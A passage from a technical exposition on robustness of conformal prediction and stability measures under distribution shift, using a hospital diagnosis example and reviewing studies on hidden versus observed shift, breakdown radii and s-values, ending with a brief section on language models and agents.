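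The age shift is larger, and a test designed for it would have an average error of at most 3.6% after 50 patients. Until the alarm, coverage would be 82.5% instead of 90%, which means about four extra missed diagnoses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the illness.

The calculation assumes that the analyst knows both distributions and has to choose between them. In practice, the analyst does not know what form the shift will take, so a monitor can miss much larger shifts. To justify a radius of 0.11, the hospital would have to list the shifts its experts consider possible and test whether its own monitor detects those larger than 0.11.

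## Predicting hidden shift from observed shift

Before doctors confirm any diagnoses, the hospital can measure the shift in its admission records but not the conditional shift. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) compared the two kinds of shift across repeated psychology experiments and found that the observed shift, suitably scaled, was usually at least as large as the conditional shift. If the same were true of hospitals, new admission records could help set a radius before the first diagnosis arrives.

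### The replication studies

The data come from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated well-known findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together they provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Most studies assigned participants at random to one of two conditions and compared the average outcomes. The recorded features include age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

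Jin and colleagues used all the data from one site, the source, but only the features from another, the target. They predicted the target site's estimate of the effect, compared the prediction with the actual estimate, and repeated this for every pair of sites.

The first 95% prediction intervals assumed no shift and covered the target estimates less than 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed covariate shift and corrected for it, by either of two standard methods, also had less than 95% coverage. Some corrected intervals had even lower coverage than the uncorrected ones, because the method underestimated the uncertainty that remained after the correction. The correction also didn't reliably bring an estimate closer to the target's. The paper plots coverage for each hypothesis but gives no values in the text.

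Each interval predicts an average for a whole site, whereas the hospital's lists concern individual patients. With 1,000 people at each site, the sampling error in the difference between two averages is about 0.045 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.1 matters a great deal for these intervals, even though it is small compared with the differences between individuals. The failure of these intervals therefore does not imply that prediction sets for individuals would fail as badly.

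### Putting both shifts on one scale

Write E₀ and E₁ for averages at the source and target sites. Suppose each participant receives the treatment with probability π, and let T be 1 for treated participants and 0 for the others. With Y as the outcome, define

ϕ = TY/π − (1 − T)Y/(1 − π).

The average of ϕ is the treatment effect. For studies that estimate a simple mean, ϕ is Y itself. Let m(x) be the source average of ϕ among people with features x. The difference between the sites then has two parts:

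E₁[ϕ] − E₀[ϕ] = (E₁[m(X)] − E₀[m(X)]) + E₁[ϕ − m(X)].

The part in brackets comes from the change in features. The other part is the conditional shift, which is zero under covariate shift and otherwise requires outcomes from the target. Jin and colleagues divide it by its standard deviation at the source:

relative conditional shift = E₁[ϕ − m(X)] / sd₀(ϕ − m(X)).

Treating the part in brackets the same way would mean dividing by the standard deviation of m(X). In social science the features often predict very little, so this number can be close to zero and the result unstable. Jin and colleagues instead use the features themselves, after transforming them so that they are uncorrelated. For L features,

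covariate shift measure = √( (1/L) Σ (E₁[X_ℓ] − E₀[X_ℓ])² / Var₀(X_ℓ) ).

When the hospital's share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the standardised difference is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the hospital also records four uncorrelated features that stay the same, the measure is √(0.75²/5) = 0.34. With 19 unchanged features, it falls to 0.17. Recording more stable features therefore makes the predicted hidden shift smaller.

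Standardisation also helps explain why earlier research seemed to show the opposite. Jin and colleagues cite welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in the features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. Suppose the features explain 5% of the variance of ϕ and both standardised shifts are 0.1. The conditional part then changes the average of ϕ by 0.1 × √0.95 = 0.097 standard deviations, and the covariate part changes it by 0.1 × √0.05 = 0.022. The conditional part is more than four times as large even though the standardised shifts are equal.

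Jin and colleagues also tried measures without standardisation and without the more stable covariate measure. Some no longer bounded the conditional shift, and others gave much wider intervals.

### The ratio of hidden to observed shift

Jin and colleagues calculated the ratio of conditional (hidden) shift to covariate (observed) shift for every pair of sites. In both projects, the ratio's absolute value was at most 1 with high probability. Shifts tended to be larger between American and non-American sites than between two American ones, but the covariate measure was still usually an upper bound on the conditional one. Pairs with larger conditional shift also tended to have larger covariate shift.

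The ratio turns directly into a prediction interval. Let θ̂ be the source estimate after correction for the target's features, t_X the covariate shift measure, and s the standard deviation of ϕ − m(X). With a limit of 1 on the ratio, the interval is

θ̂ ± t_X × s.

For an adjusted effect of 0.40, a t_X of 0.12 and an s of 2, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.64. These intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases. This coverage result restates the evidence from the ratios, since the interval contains the target estimate exactly when the ratio is between −1 and 1.

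Someone who wants a different confidence level can use quantiles of the ratio. Jin and colleagues found that these resembled normal quantiles and suggested multiplying the standard normal ones by a constant such as 0.75. With that constant, the ratio would be within 1 only 82% of the time, and the 95% limit would be 1.47. A 95% limit of 1 would require a constant of about 0.51. Whether the ratio stays within 1 with "high probability" therefore depends on the hypothesis, and 1 isn't a natural limit.

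The pairs also overlap. If all 36 Many Labs sites tested a hypothesis, there were 1,260 ordered pairs, and each site belonged to 70 of them (5.6%). Average coverage could therefore be close to 95% even if the intervals failed for almost every pair that included one unusual site. A similarly unusual hospital could have coverage far below the average.

### Many small random changes

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a random-shift model. U stands for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome. The model divides all combinations of X and U into M cells, each with probability 1/M at the source. Each cell receives an independent, positive random weight W, and its probability at the target is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. For example, one cell might contain older people with a certain income and an unrecorded habit, who happen to be slightly more common at the target.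 Under this model, the shift is no more likely to go in one direction than in another.

Consider the average of any fixed function ψ in a sample of n₀ people at the source and n₁ at the target. As the samples and the number of cells grow, the difference between the two averages approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) Var₀(ψ) + δ² Var₀(E₀[ψ | X, U]).

The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second is the extra variance from the shift, with

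δ² = Var(W) / (M × E[W]²).

The published theorem has E[W²] in place of Var(W). This cannot be right, because it implies that constant weights produce a shift. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses the variance.

The same δ² applies to every function, whether or not it involves the outcome. The features the hospital can observe therefore provide information about the strength of changes it cannot observe, but not about their direction.

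In these experiments, the conditional shift is the smaller of the two because treatment is assigned at random at every site. The shift therefore does not affect the variation in ϕ that comes from assignment. If a treatment had the same effect on everyone, a change in who took part would change the average age but not the effect, and the conditional measure would contain only sampling error.

The limit of 1 from the psychology experiments relies on the coin toss in their design, which the hospital doesn't have. If the diagnosis depends only on recorded and unrecorded features, the conditional and covariate shifts have the same variance under the model. With many features, the ratio then approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it lies between -1 and 1 only 68% of the time, and covering it 95% of the time takes a limit of 1.96. With only five features, chance variation in the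 covariate measure raises that limit to about 2.57.

### Random shifts and adversarial balls

A divergence ball has to allow for a shift that concentrates entirely on the event the user cares about, whereas the random-shift model spreads the same total change over many unrelated directions. Suppose there are 10,000 cells and each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The chi-squared divergence between the two populations is then about 0.125. Within a ball of that radius, a group that makes up 20% of patients could grow to 40%. Under the random model, its share would typically change by about 0.2 percentage points. The two changes differ by a factor of 100, the square root of the number of cells.

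Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a similar calculation for the mean of a normal variable with variance 1. An interval that holds for every distribution within a KL divergence of ρ is the sample mean plus or minus

z/√n + √(2ρ),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 records and ρ = 0.01, the sampling part is 0.062 and the shift part is 0.141. If random weights on 10,000 cells produced the same divergence, the total would be about 0.062, because the shift would add almost nothing to the mean.

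Jin and colleagues compared their intervals with worst-case intervals of this kind. They placed a KL ball around a distribution that combined the target's features with the source's outcomes given those features. They set the ball's radius to the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences over all pairs of sites. A user could not do this for a new site, because estimating those divergences requires the target's outcomes. The worst-case intervals reached 95% coverage in both projects but were much wider than the ratio-based ones.

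The worst-case method assumed an adversarial shift and used one very large radius for every pair, while the other method narrowed its intervals for pairs whose features had barely moved. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences, so a worst-case method whose radius depended on t_X might have closed part of the gap. The KL divergence here is taken in the opposite direction from the one in Cauchois and colleagues' method, so the hospital could not use a radius from this study in that method.

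To test what past data could add, Jin and colleagues then took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratio from some hypotheses and used them as limits for other hypotheses at the same sites. Coverage was close to 95%. The intervals were much narrower than the worst-case ones, and almost as narrow as intervals whose limits came from the true ratios for the new hypotheses.

The hospital could do something similar with the nine year-to-year changes in its old labelled records, using the largest past ratio as a 90% limit. This assumes that the coming year's ratio is exchangeable with the past ones. That assumption may be easier to defend than exchangeable shift sizes, because a year in which both kinds of shift are unusually large can still have an ordinary ratio. Suppose the largest past ratio for missed diagnoses is 1.5 and this year's t_X is 0.1. For lists with 90% coverage, the miss indicator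 has a standard deviation of 0.3, so conditional shift should lower coverage by at most about 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.5 percentage points. The hospital would still have to correct for the change in its patients' features.

### Turning the measure into a radius

Under the random-shift model, ordinary split conformal prediction needs no radius to reach 90% coverage on average over possible deployments. Each cell is as likely to gain patients as to lose them, so its expected probability doesn't change. But this is an average, and a hospital's coverage next year may be lower. If the hospital's threshold has calibration coverage β, next year's coverage has a standard deviation of about δ√(β(1 − β)).

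To estimate δ², Jin and Rothenhäusler compare the differences in the features with the differences that sampling alone would produce. In the simplest case, the estimate is the average squared standardised difference minus (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes. Suppose the hospital has 999 records from each year and 20 uncorrelated features, with an average squared difference of 0.012. Sampling accounts for 0.002 of this, which leaves δ² = 0.010 and δ = 0.1. At the ordinary threshold, coverage would then vary by about 3 percentage points from one possible deployment to another and would be above 85% with 95% probability.

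This gives a chi-squared radius for the two outcomes "covered" and "not covered". At 95% confidence it is

ρ = 1.645² × δ² / 2,

or 0.0135 in the example. The formula for g⁻¹ then gives the 0.939 quantile for a 90% target. Twenty features leave δ² uncertain, however, and an upper 95% limit on it is about 0.020. That limit doubles the radius to 0.027 and raises the level to 0.951. The combined confidence is then at least 90%.

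The same features show that the divergence between whole records is larger than this radius. For uncorrelated features, it must be at least half the sum of the squared standardised differences, or about 0.10 in the example after subtracting the sampling error. It could be far higher, since under the model it is Mδ²/2, where M, the number of cells, is unknown. It would be 5 with a thousand cells and 5,000 with a million. The small radius works for coverage only because the model assumes that shifts do not favour the patients whom the lists miss.

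The relative conditional shift also cannot supply the radius for Ai and Ren's ball, which has to contain the conditional shift at almost every x. The measure is an average over all patients, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% for half the patients and falls from 30% to 10% for the other half, the measure for misses is zero and overall coverage is unchanged, but the conditional divergence for the first half is at least 0.22.

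### When some changes are systematic

The closure of the geriatric clinic is a single cause that shifts the age mix in one direction, unlike a shift made up of many small random changes. Jin and Rothenhäusler's hybrid model allows for both kinds of change. In it, the likelihood ratio between target and source is a fixed function of some of the features, multiplied by a random weight for each cell. The user corrects for the fixed part by weighting and treats the random part as extra variance.

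A feature belongs to the fixed part if it has moved much further than random shift and sampling would suggest. With δ² = 0.010 and 999 records from each year, a standardised difference is typically about √0.012 = 0.11 in size. The age difference of 0.75 is almost seven times as large, so the hospital would treat age separately. Including age when estimating δ² would make the estimate too high. Jin and Rothenhäusler advise treating these data-driven steps as heuristics, because their theory assumes that the user already knows which features have shifted systematically.

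They also use δ² to decide how much weight old data deserve. For estimating next year's average outcome, n₀ source records are worth

1 / (1/n₀ + δ²)

records from the target. With δ² = 0.010, the hospital's 999 old records are worth about 91 new ones, and no number of old records can be worth more than 100.

### Where the link can fail

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, where researchers tried to keep everything the same and differences arose by accident. They expect problems if one site deliberately recruits students and another middle-aged people, or if researchers change the experimental materials.

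Jin and colleagues did test one dataset with deliberate differences. It covered four hypotheses and 13 participant panels, which other researchers had selected for their diversity. The covariate measure was still an upper limit for most pairs, and the intervals reached their target coverage but were much wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues suggest that selecting for diversity made the panels differ more in recorded features than in unrecorded ones.

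Observed shift can also underpredict hidden shift. If researchers recruit so that every site has the same mix of recorded features, the covariate measure is zero, but the hidden differences may be large. Jin and colleagues recommend a worst-case analysis in that situation. The hospital faces a similar problem with the new virus, which causes a small observed shift and a large hidden one. A revised definition of a disease could have the same effect.

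Later studies have extended the random-shift model, though on limited evidence. Jin and Rothenhäusler tested their methods on the Pipeline data, the deliberately diverse panels, and survey data from several US states. Their estimates of site averages had consistently lower mean squared errors than weighting methods did, and coverage improved where correcting for covariate shift alone had been insufficient. This is not an independent replication, because two of the three datasets had already appeared in the earlier paper and the two papers share two authors.

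*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) applies the model to prediction. It starts with a diagnostic where the differences between source and target were approximately normal but more variable than sampling error could explain. In the hospital example, the variance would be six times what sampling alone would give. This pattern supports the idea of many small changes, but it does not establish that diagnoses shift no more than admission records do. The hospital can check that only with labelled data from its own past.

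## Reporting the guarantee as a function of the radius

A developer who cannot justify any single radius can publish the guarantee at every radius. This guarantee curve gives the lowest coverage, or the highest risk, that a shift of each size could cause. Readers can then choose a radius based on how far they think their data may shift. A reader who needs a minimum coverage can look up the breakdown radius, the smallest shift at which the guarantee falls below that minimum.

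### A coverage curve

Suppose the hospital calibrates its lists at 95%, and its doctors consider them unusable below 80%. The two-outcome formula gives the worst coverage at each radius:

| Radius | Chi-squared | KL | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.940 |
| 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.850 |
| 0.2 | 0.812 | 0.764 | 0.750 |

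Putting 0.95 and 0.80 into the divergence itself gives the breakdown radius:

- chi-squared: (0.95 − 0.80)² / (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.237
- KL: 0.8 log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.05) = 0.140
- TV: 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15

All three numbers correspond to the same rise in the miss rate, from 5% to 20%, so the lists are no more robust under chi-squared than under KL.

If a reader expects the prevalence of one disease to rise from 5% to 10%, the chi-squared divergence is 0.026 and the guaranteed coverage is 0.90. For a reader who expects the share of older patients to rise from 20% to 50%, the divergence is 0.281 and the guarantee drops to 0.787, just below the floor. The lists may still work for the second reader. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of shift detection for models of tabular data, reports shifts in income and hospital-readmission data that did not harm accuracy.

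The curve depends only on the calibrated level and the divergence, so a poor classifier calibrated at 95% also breaks down at 0.237. A coverage curve for an f-divergence can therefore help readers decide whether to trust one set of lists, but not which of two classifiers calibrated at the same level to choose.

Econometricians use the same approach for causal claims. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) starts from the assumption that recorded features account for who receives a treatment. It defines the breakdown point as the furthest one can relax that assumption and still conclude that the average effect is not negative. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) uses the term differently, for changes to individual observations in a sample rather than a shift in the population.

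### What to print beside the curve

A breakdown radius of 0.237 is easy to misread without its definition. The next table shows how the number changes under other conventions.

| What to state | Convention behind 0.237 | Result under another convention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Chi-squared | 0.140 for KL, 0.15 for TV |
| Normalisation | Factor of 1/2 | 0.474 without it |
| Direction | Deployment relative to calibration | 0.070 if reversed |
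| Space | Scores | Depends on the model and the variables |
| Sample size and confidence | Average over calibration sets | About 0.16 with 999 records and 95% confidence |

For KL, reversing the direction changes 0.140 to 0.094, and using base-2 logarithms changes it to 0.202.

Readers can safely use this curve with a limit on the divergence between the distributions of whole records, but a limit for the inputs alone is safe only under covariate shift.

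The guarantee also depends on the calibration sample size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that coverage before any shift varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution, and that applying the worst-case formula to this distribution gives the distribution of robust coverage. With 999 records, the hospital can be 95% confident that its lists cover at least 93.8% of unshifted patients, and starting from 93.8% lowers the breakdown radius to about 0.16. With 99 records, the coverage bound is 91.0% and the breakdown radius is about 0.074.

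*Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) defines a similar radius for statistical conclusions and treats the permitted changes and their metric as part of the scientific specification. An analyst who picks them after seeing the results could choose whichever metric makes the conclusion look most stable.

### The smallest shift that raises a cost

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, extend the breakdown radius from coverage to any cost. Let R be the cost of one case, such as a prediction error or the expense of a delay, and P its present distribution. The user names an unacceptable expected cost y, above the present average. The stability of the system is

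I(y) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) among distributions Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y.

Searching over all distributions sounds impossible, but the problem reduces to a search over one number. For any λ ≥ 0, let P_λ be the distribution whose likelihood ratio to P is

e^(λR) / E_P[e^(λR)].

This exponential tilt makes costly cases more common, and a larger λ does so more strongly. For every Q, splitting the logarithm of its likelihood ratio gives

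KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_λ) + λE_Q[R] − log E_P[e^(λR)].

The first term on the right is never negative, and E_Q[R] is at least y. Every harmful Q therefore satisfies

KL(Q‖P) ≥ λy − log E_P[e^(λR)].

The bound is exact if Q is the tilted distribution with average cost y, because the first term is then zero. The stability is therefore the largest value of the right-hand side over λ, and the tilted distribution at that λ is the smallest harmful shift.

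Take an exponential cost with mean 1 and set y = 2. Here E_P[e^(λR)] = 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1, so the task is to maximise 2λ + log(1 − λ). The maximum is at λ = 1/2, which gives

I(2) = 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307.

The tilted distribution is exponential with mean 2. For other thresholds y, the formula is y − 1 − log y, which gives 0.095 at y = 1.5 and 0.901 at y = 3.

If R is 1 when a list misses the diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and its present average is 0.05, then I(y) at a threshold of y = 0.20 is 0.140, the KL breakdown radius found above. For a general cost, a plot of I(y) depends on the system's whole cost distribution, unlike a coverage curve, so it can distinguish two systems with the same average cost.

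### Why severe thresholds are hard to estimate

To estimate stability, Namkoong and colleagues replace E_P[e^(λR)] with its average over n observed costs and search for the best λ. But a few very high costs can dominate this average. For the exponential cost, the variance of e^(λR) is infinite once λ reaches 1/2, which happens at y = 2.

They study costs whose tails resemble those of a gamma distribution with shape a, between 1/2 and 1, and tail rate σ, where a larger σ makes very high costs rarer. The best possible worst-case error shrinks at the rate

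n^(−min(1/2, a/(σy))),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The estimator described above attains this rate, and no other can improve on it. With a = 0.9 and σ = 1, halving the error takes about 4 times as much data at y = 1.5, 22 times at y = 4 and 1,024 times at y = 9.

The proof that no estimator does better uses two cost distributions that differ only slightly, far out in the tail. Samples rarely fall there, so no estimator can reliably tell the distributions apart, even though their stabilities differ. Lighter tails make the problem harder at a fixed y, because the costs that matter occur less often. If the user does not know σ, the error may shrink no faster than 1/log n.

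The estimate can also overstate stability, which is the more dangerous error. If y is above every observed cost, no reweighting of the sample can raise the average cost to y, so the estimated stability is infinite. With 100 exponential costs and y = 5, this happens about half the time, although the true stability is 2.39. Losses with a known maximum, such as a miss, avoid the infinite variance, but a sample with no misses would still make the lists look perfectly stable.

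### Queues and visits to the doctor

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on two problems. The first was a simulated queue with one server and three types of job, whose costs grew with the square of the time each job spent waiting and being served. They compared three policies:

- a classical rule that serves the job with the highest product of marginal cost and service rate
- a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the simulator
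- first in, first out

They ran each policy 100,000 times and set y at 3,721, about twice the average cost of the neural network.

In the second problem, they trained three classifiers on the 2015 US National Health Interview Survey to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. The data had 396 features, but the stability measure allowed only a core set to shift, including age-related and employment variables such as retirement status. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the best model's error.

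| System | Ordinary performance | Stability (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, classical rule | Cost of 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Queue, neural network | Cost of 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Queue, first in, first out | Cost of 2,337 | 0.108 |
| Doctor visits, LightGBM (boosted trees) | 14.87% error | 0.638 |
| Doctor visits, logistic regression | 15.03% error | 0.965 |
| Doctor visits, random forest | 15.29% error | 0.709 |

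In both problems, the system with the best ordinary performance was not the most stable. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five shifts in the queue, such as a sudden rise in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service, and found the classical rule considerably more robust than the neural network. Their stability had differed by only 0.011 at y = 3,721, though the difference grew at higher thresholds.

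The survey's data ran to 2018, so the models could be tested on real changes. LightGBM's performance deteriorated substantially in later years, while that of the other two models did not. LightGBM had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, and the distribution of that variable changed a lot. LightGBM was also the least stable model at every threshold from 28% to 50%, so the warning about it did not depend on the choice of 44%.

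In the same test, logistic regression scored well above the random forest on the measure, but the two performed similarly in later years. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. It did identify the worst of three models, which a random guess would do one time in three.

### Shifts in one named variable

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply a similar idea to statistical findings. Their question is how small a shift could reduce an estimate θ, such as an average or a regression slope, to zero. The s-value is

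s = e^(−D), where D is the smallest KL divergence from the data to a distribution with θ = 0.

An s-value near 1 means a tiny shift could change the sign, and an s-value of 0 means no reweighting could. For the average of a variable Z, s is the smallest value of E[e^(λZ)] over λ, as derived above.

The number can be read as a subgroup share. Restricting the data to a subgroup with share w is a shift with a KL divergence of −log w, so no subgroup with a share above s can reverse the sign. This threshold can be very conservative. For the hospital's 80% floor, it is e^(−0.140) = 0.87, but a direct calculation shows that coverage is at least 80% in any subgroup with at least a quarter of the patients.

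Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. If Z is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then s = e^(−μ²/(2σ²)), which exceeds 0.6 when the mean is within about one standard deviation of zero. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, common in social science, has an s-value of 0.98. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann acknowledge that very small unrestricted shifts can usually change the sign of a finding, and they recommend limiting the kinds of shift considered.

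The directional s-value does this by letting only the distribution of a named variable E change. The distribution of everything else, given E, stays fixed. For an average,

s_E = the smallest value of E[e^(λm(E))] over λ, where m(e) is the average of Z when E = e.

The hospital can do the same for coverage. Its earlier lists, calibrated at 90%, covered 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. If only the age mix can change, coverage falls to 80% when older patients rise from 20% to 60% of admissions. That shift is a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, nine times the unrestricted breakdown radius of 0.056. The breakdown radius for age also differs between classifiers with the same overall coverage. A classifier that covered 90% of both groups would have none, because its coverage would stay at 90% whatever the age mix.

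Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate both versions with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of 11 points each that all have a regression slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217. In the first dataset, the points scatter around a straight line. Its s-value is 0.465, but it is 0 when only the distribution of X may shift, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. In the second, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls, and the s-value is 0.63 in both versions. Shifting the distribution of X towards the falling part would reverse the slope.

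The other two datasets receive s-values of 0, which are misleading. In the fourth, ten points share one value of X, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. No reweighting can change the slope's sign, but a single new observation might. In the third, the s-value of 0 appears to be wrong. A line through two of the points, (13, 12.74) and (14, 8.84), slopes downwards, so the s-value must be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that for estimates like regression slopes, the search may stop at a local optimum, which makes a finding look more stable than it is.

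Their policy example is a US employment programme with 722 participants. The programme raised average earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. Shifting the distribution of age, education or earlier earnings alone could reverse the sign. Other researchers had split the data into two parts, and the effect was $1,637 in one and −$848 in the other. But a 95% confidence interval for the overall effect already includes zero, so the sign was in doubt before any shift.

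Subbaswamy and colleagues checked a restricted curve against a second hospital. They plotted a sepsis model's accuracy on the worst subset of each size drawn from 10,000 patients, allowing only the ordering of laboratory tests to change. The first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients and the second for 23%. The worst subset with an ordering rate of 23% contained 39% of the data. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subset and within its 95% confidence interval.

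This is good evidence that such a curve can describe a real shift. However, the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to find the right point on it, and the two hospitals belonged to the same network and had similar patients. The confidence intervals also widened as the subsets shrank. A model designed to withstand changes in test ordering was significantly better than the ordinary one only on subsets of 10% or less.

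### Confidence when readers choose the radius

A 95% confidence interval at each radius does not give 95% confidence in the whole curve. If a developer plots ten radii and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is 40%. Errors at neighbouring radii are usually correlated, which lowers this probability, but it can still be well above 5%. A reader who studies the curve before picking a favourable radius needs a uniform band, which contains the entire true curve with the stated confidence.

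*A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (2014) makes this point for sensitivity analysis in general: a uniform band, unlike separate intervals, provides a valid test that a result holds across a range of settings. The uniform band is wider, considerably so in *A Semiparametric Approach to Model-based Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Studies* (2019), which plots both kinds of 90% band for an analysis of war and political participation.

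The hospital's coverage curve is an easier case because the only estimated quantity is coverage before the shift. Worst-case coverage rises with pre-shift coverage at every radius, so the lower limit of 93.8% on pre-shift coverage gives a valid lower limit for the whole curve without further adjustment.

Confidence at a single radius is also enough for a breakdown radius if the floor is fixed in advance and both the curve and its lower limit fall as the radius grows. The developer can then overstate the breakdown radius only when the lower limit is above the curve at the true breakdown radius. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) likewise treats uniformity as unnecessary for a single breakdown point, but builds uniform lower bands for a frontier, which shows how the breakdown point of one assumption changes as another is relaxed. A reader who chooses the floor after seeing the curve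 needs the uniform band.

### Distances that disagree

Two systems can change places when the distance changes. Suppose system A has the exponential cost with mean 1. System B costs 2.1 with probability 1/2.1 and nothing otherwise, so its mean is also 1. The smallest shifts that raise the expected cost to 2 are:

| Distance | System A | System B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.307 | 0.546 | B |
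| Chi-squared | 0.500 | 0.455 | A |
| Wasserstein, on the costs | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Under KL, a shift with a small divergence can harm system A by making its rare, very high costs more common. The same shift has an infinite chi-squared divergence, and the harmful shift with the smallest chi-squared divergence is milder. Under either divergence, a shift that harms system B has to make the cost of 2.1 almost certain. Under the Wasserstein distance, the costs of either system have to move by at least 1 on average to raise the mean by 1.

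Coverage is simpler, because its worst case under any f-divergence depends on the lists only through their miss rate, so all f-divergences rank two sets of lists the same way. A distance based on movement can still reverse the order, since it depends on how many scores lie just below each threshold. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) measures stability with optimal transport, the family of distances that includes Wasserstein, and allows a shift to change both the values of cases and their weights. The user must then decide how much each kind of change counts.

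### Tolerable losses and plausible shifts

The main argument for this approach is that people can state a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible divergence. Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can judge an acceptable expense or error rate from past data and knowledge of their field, but that people usually cannot reason on the scale of distribution shifts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also calls stability measures more intuitive than methods that require a set size in advance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) likewise starts from operational targets, such as keeping a cost within budget.

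Doctors can more easily discuss whether missing one diagnosis in five is acceptable than whether a chi-squared divergence of 0.237 is. Their answer strongly affects the radius. For lists calibrated at 95%, raising the coverage floor from 80% to 85% cuts the breakdown radius from 0.237 to 0.105, and lowering the floor to 75% raises the radius to 0.421.

Setting a target loss is sometimes equivalent to choosing a radius, but not always. In a pricing problem, *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) proves that each radius has a revenue target that gives the same selling mechanism. But *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives counterexamples in which the decision chosen for a target is not the robust choice at any radius.

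A tolerable loss is enough to compare systems if one system's curve is better at every radius. In the queue, the curves cross. The neural network had the lower cost without a shift, but the classical rule withstood a larger shift before its cost doubled. The neural network is therefore the better choice for a manager who expects almost no change, and the classical rule is better for one who expects large changes.

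Deciding whether to deploy a system also requires a judgment about how large the shift will be. A breakdown radius of 0.237 is reassuring only to someone who expects a smaller shift. Namkoong and colleagues cite the finding that smoking causes lung cancer as a success for this kind of reasoning. The finding was credible because an unrecorded cause, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain the data. Scientists could judge that effect unrealistic because they already knew something about how strong such causes are.

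Epidemiologists now often report an E-value, the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that researchers have misused E-values and call for reporting guidelines, but they also point out that omitting E-values can be worse. Of 69 comparison papers without E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss unrecorded factors.

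Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest putting stability values in context by measuring the divergence between real datasets, such as surveys from different countries. Benchmark distances have the weaknesses described earlier, but they are easier to defend when they compare a single named variable. Using data on national savings, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann show that if the distribution of disposable income shifts by at most 0.5 in KL divergence, the estimated coefficient for the share of people under 15 stays at or below −0.2. An economist can compare that 0.5 with past changes in the income distribution.

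The hospital may find the breakdown radius most useful when it is stated in terms of patient mix instead of a divergence: "Coverage stays above 80% until older patients make up 60% of admissions." A manager can compare that threshold with local population forecasts. The statement holds only while coverage within each age group stays the same, so the hospital should print that condition beside it, along with the unrestricted radius of 0.056.

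## Language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply conformal methods to language models and agents, but the shift radius is even harder to choose for these systems than for the hospital. The hospital can describe a shift by its share of older patients because admission records have named fields. A language model receives free text. An agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a file system, also receives whatever the tools return.

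### Why prompts are harder than records

Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so counting them isn't a workable way to estimate a likelihood ratio. Researchers usually convert prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They can then compute a distance, but it depends on the embedding model, and an f-divergence between embeddings is only a lower bound on the divergence between the prompts. Adding the word "not" to a question can also reverse the right answer while barely changing the embedding.

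A language model's answers influence the prompts users send later. When a model refuses a request, some users rephrase it, and those who find a wording that works may share it. An agent changes its own inputs more directly, since each file it edits or page it opens affects what it reads next. Replacing the model therefore also changes the deployment distribution.

Small shifts can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step the distribution of its next input, given everything so far, differs from the tested one by a chi-squared divergence of at most 0.01. By the rule for combining limits, the divergence for the whole task can reach (1.02⁵⁰ − 1)/2 = 0.85. A 90% guarantee for whole tasks then requires the 0.995 quantile, compared with 0.935 for a single step. The calibration examples must also be whole tasks, because steps within a task depend on one another.

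### Distances printed beside a guarantee

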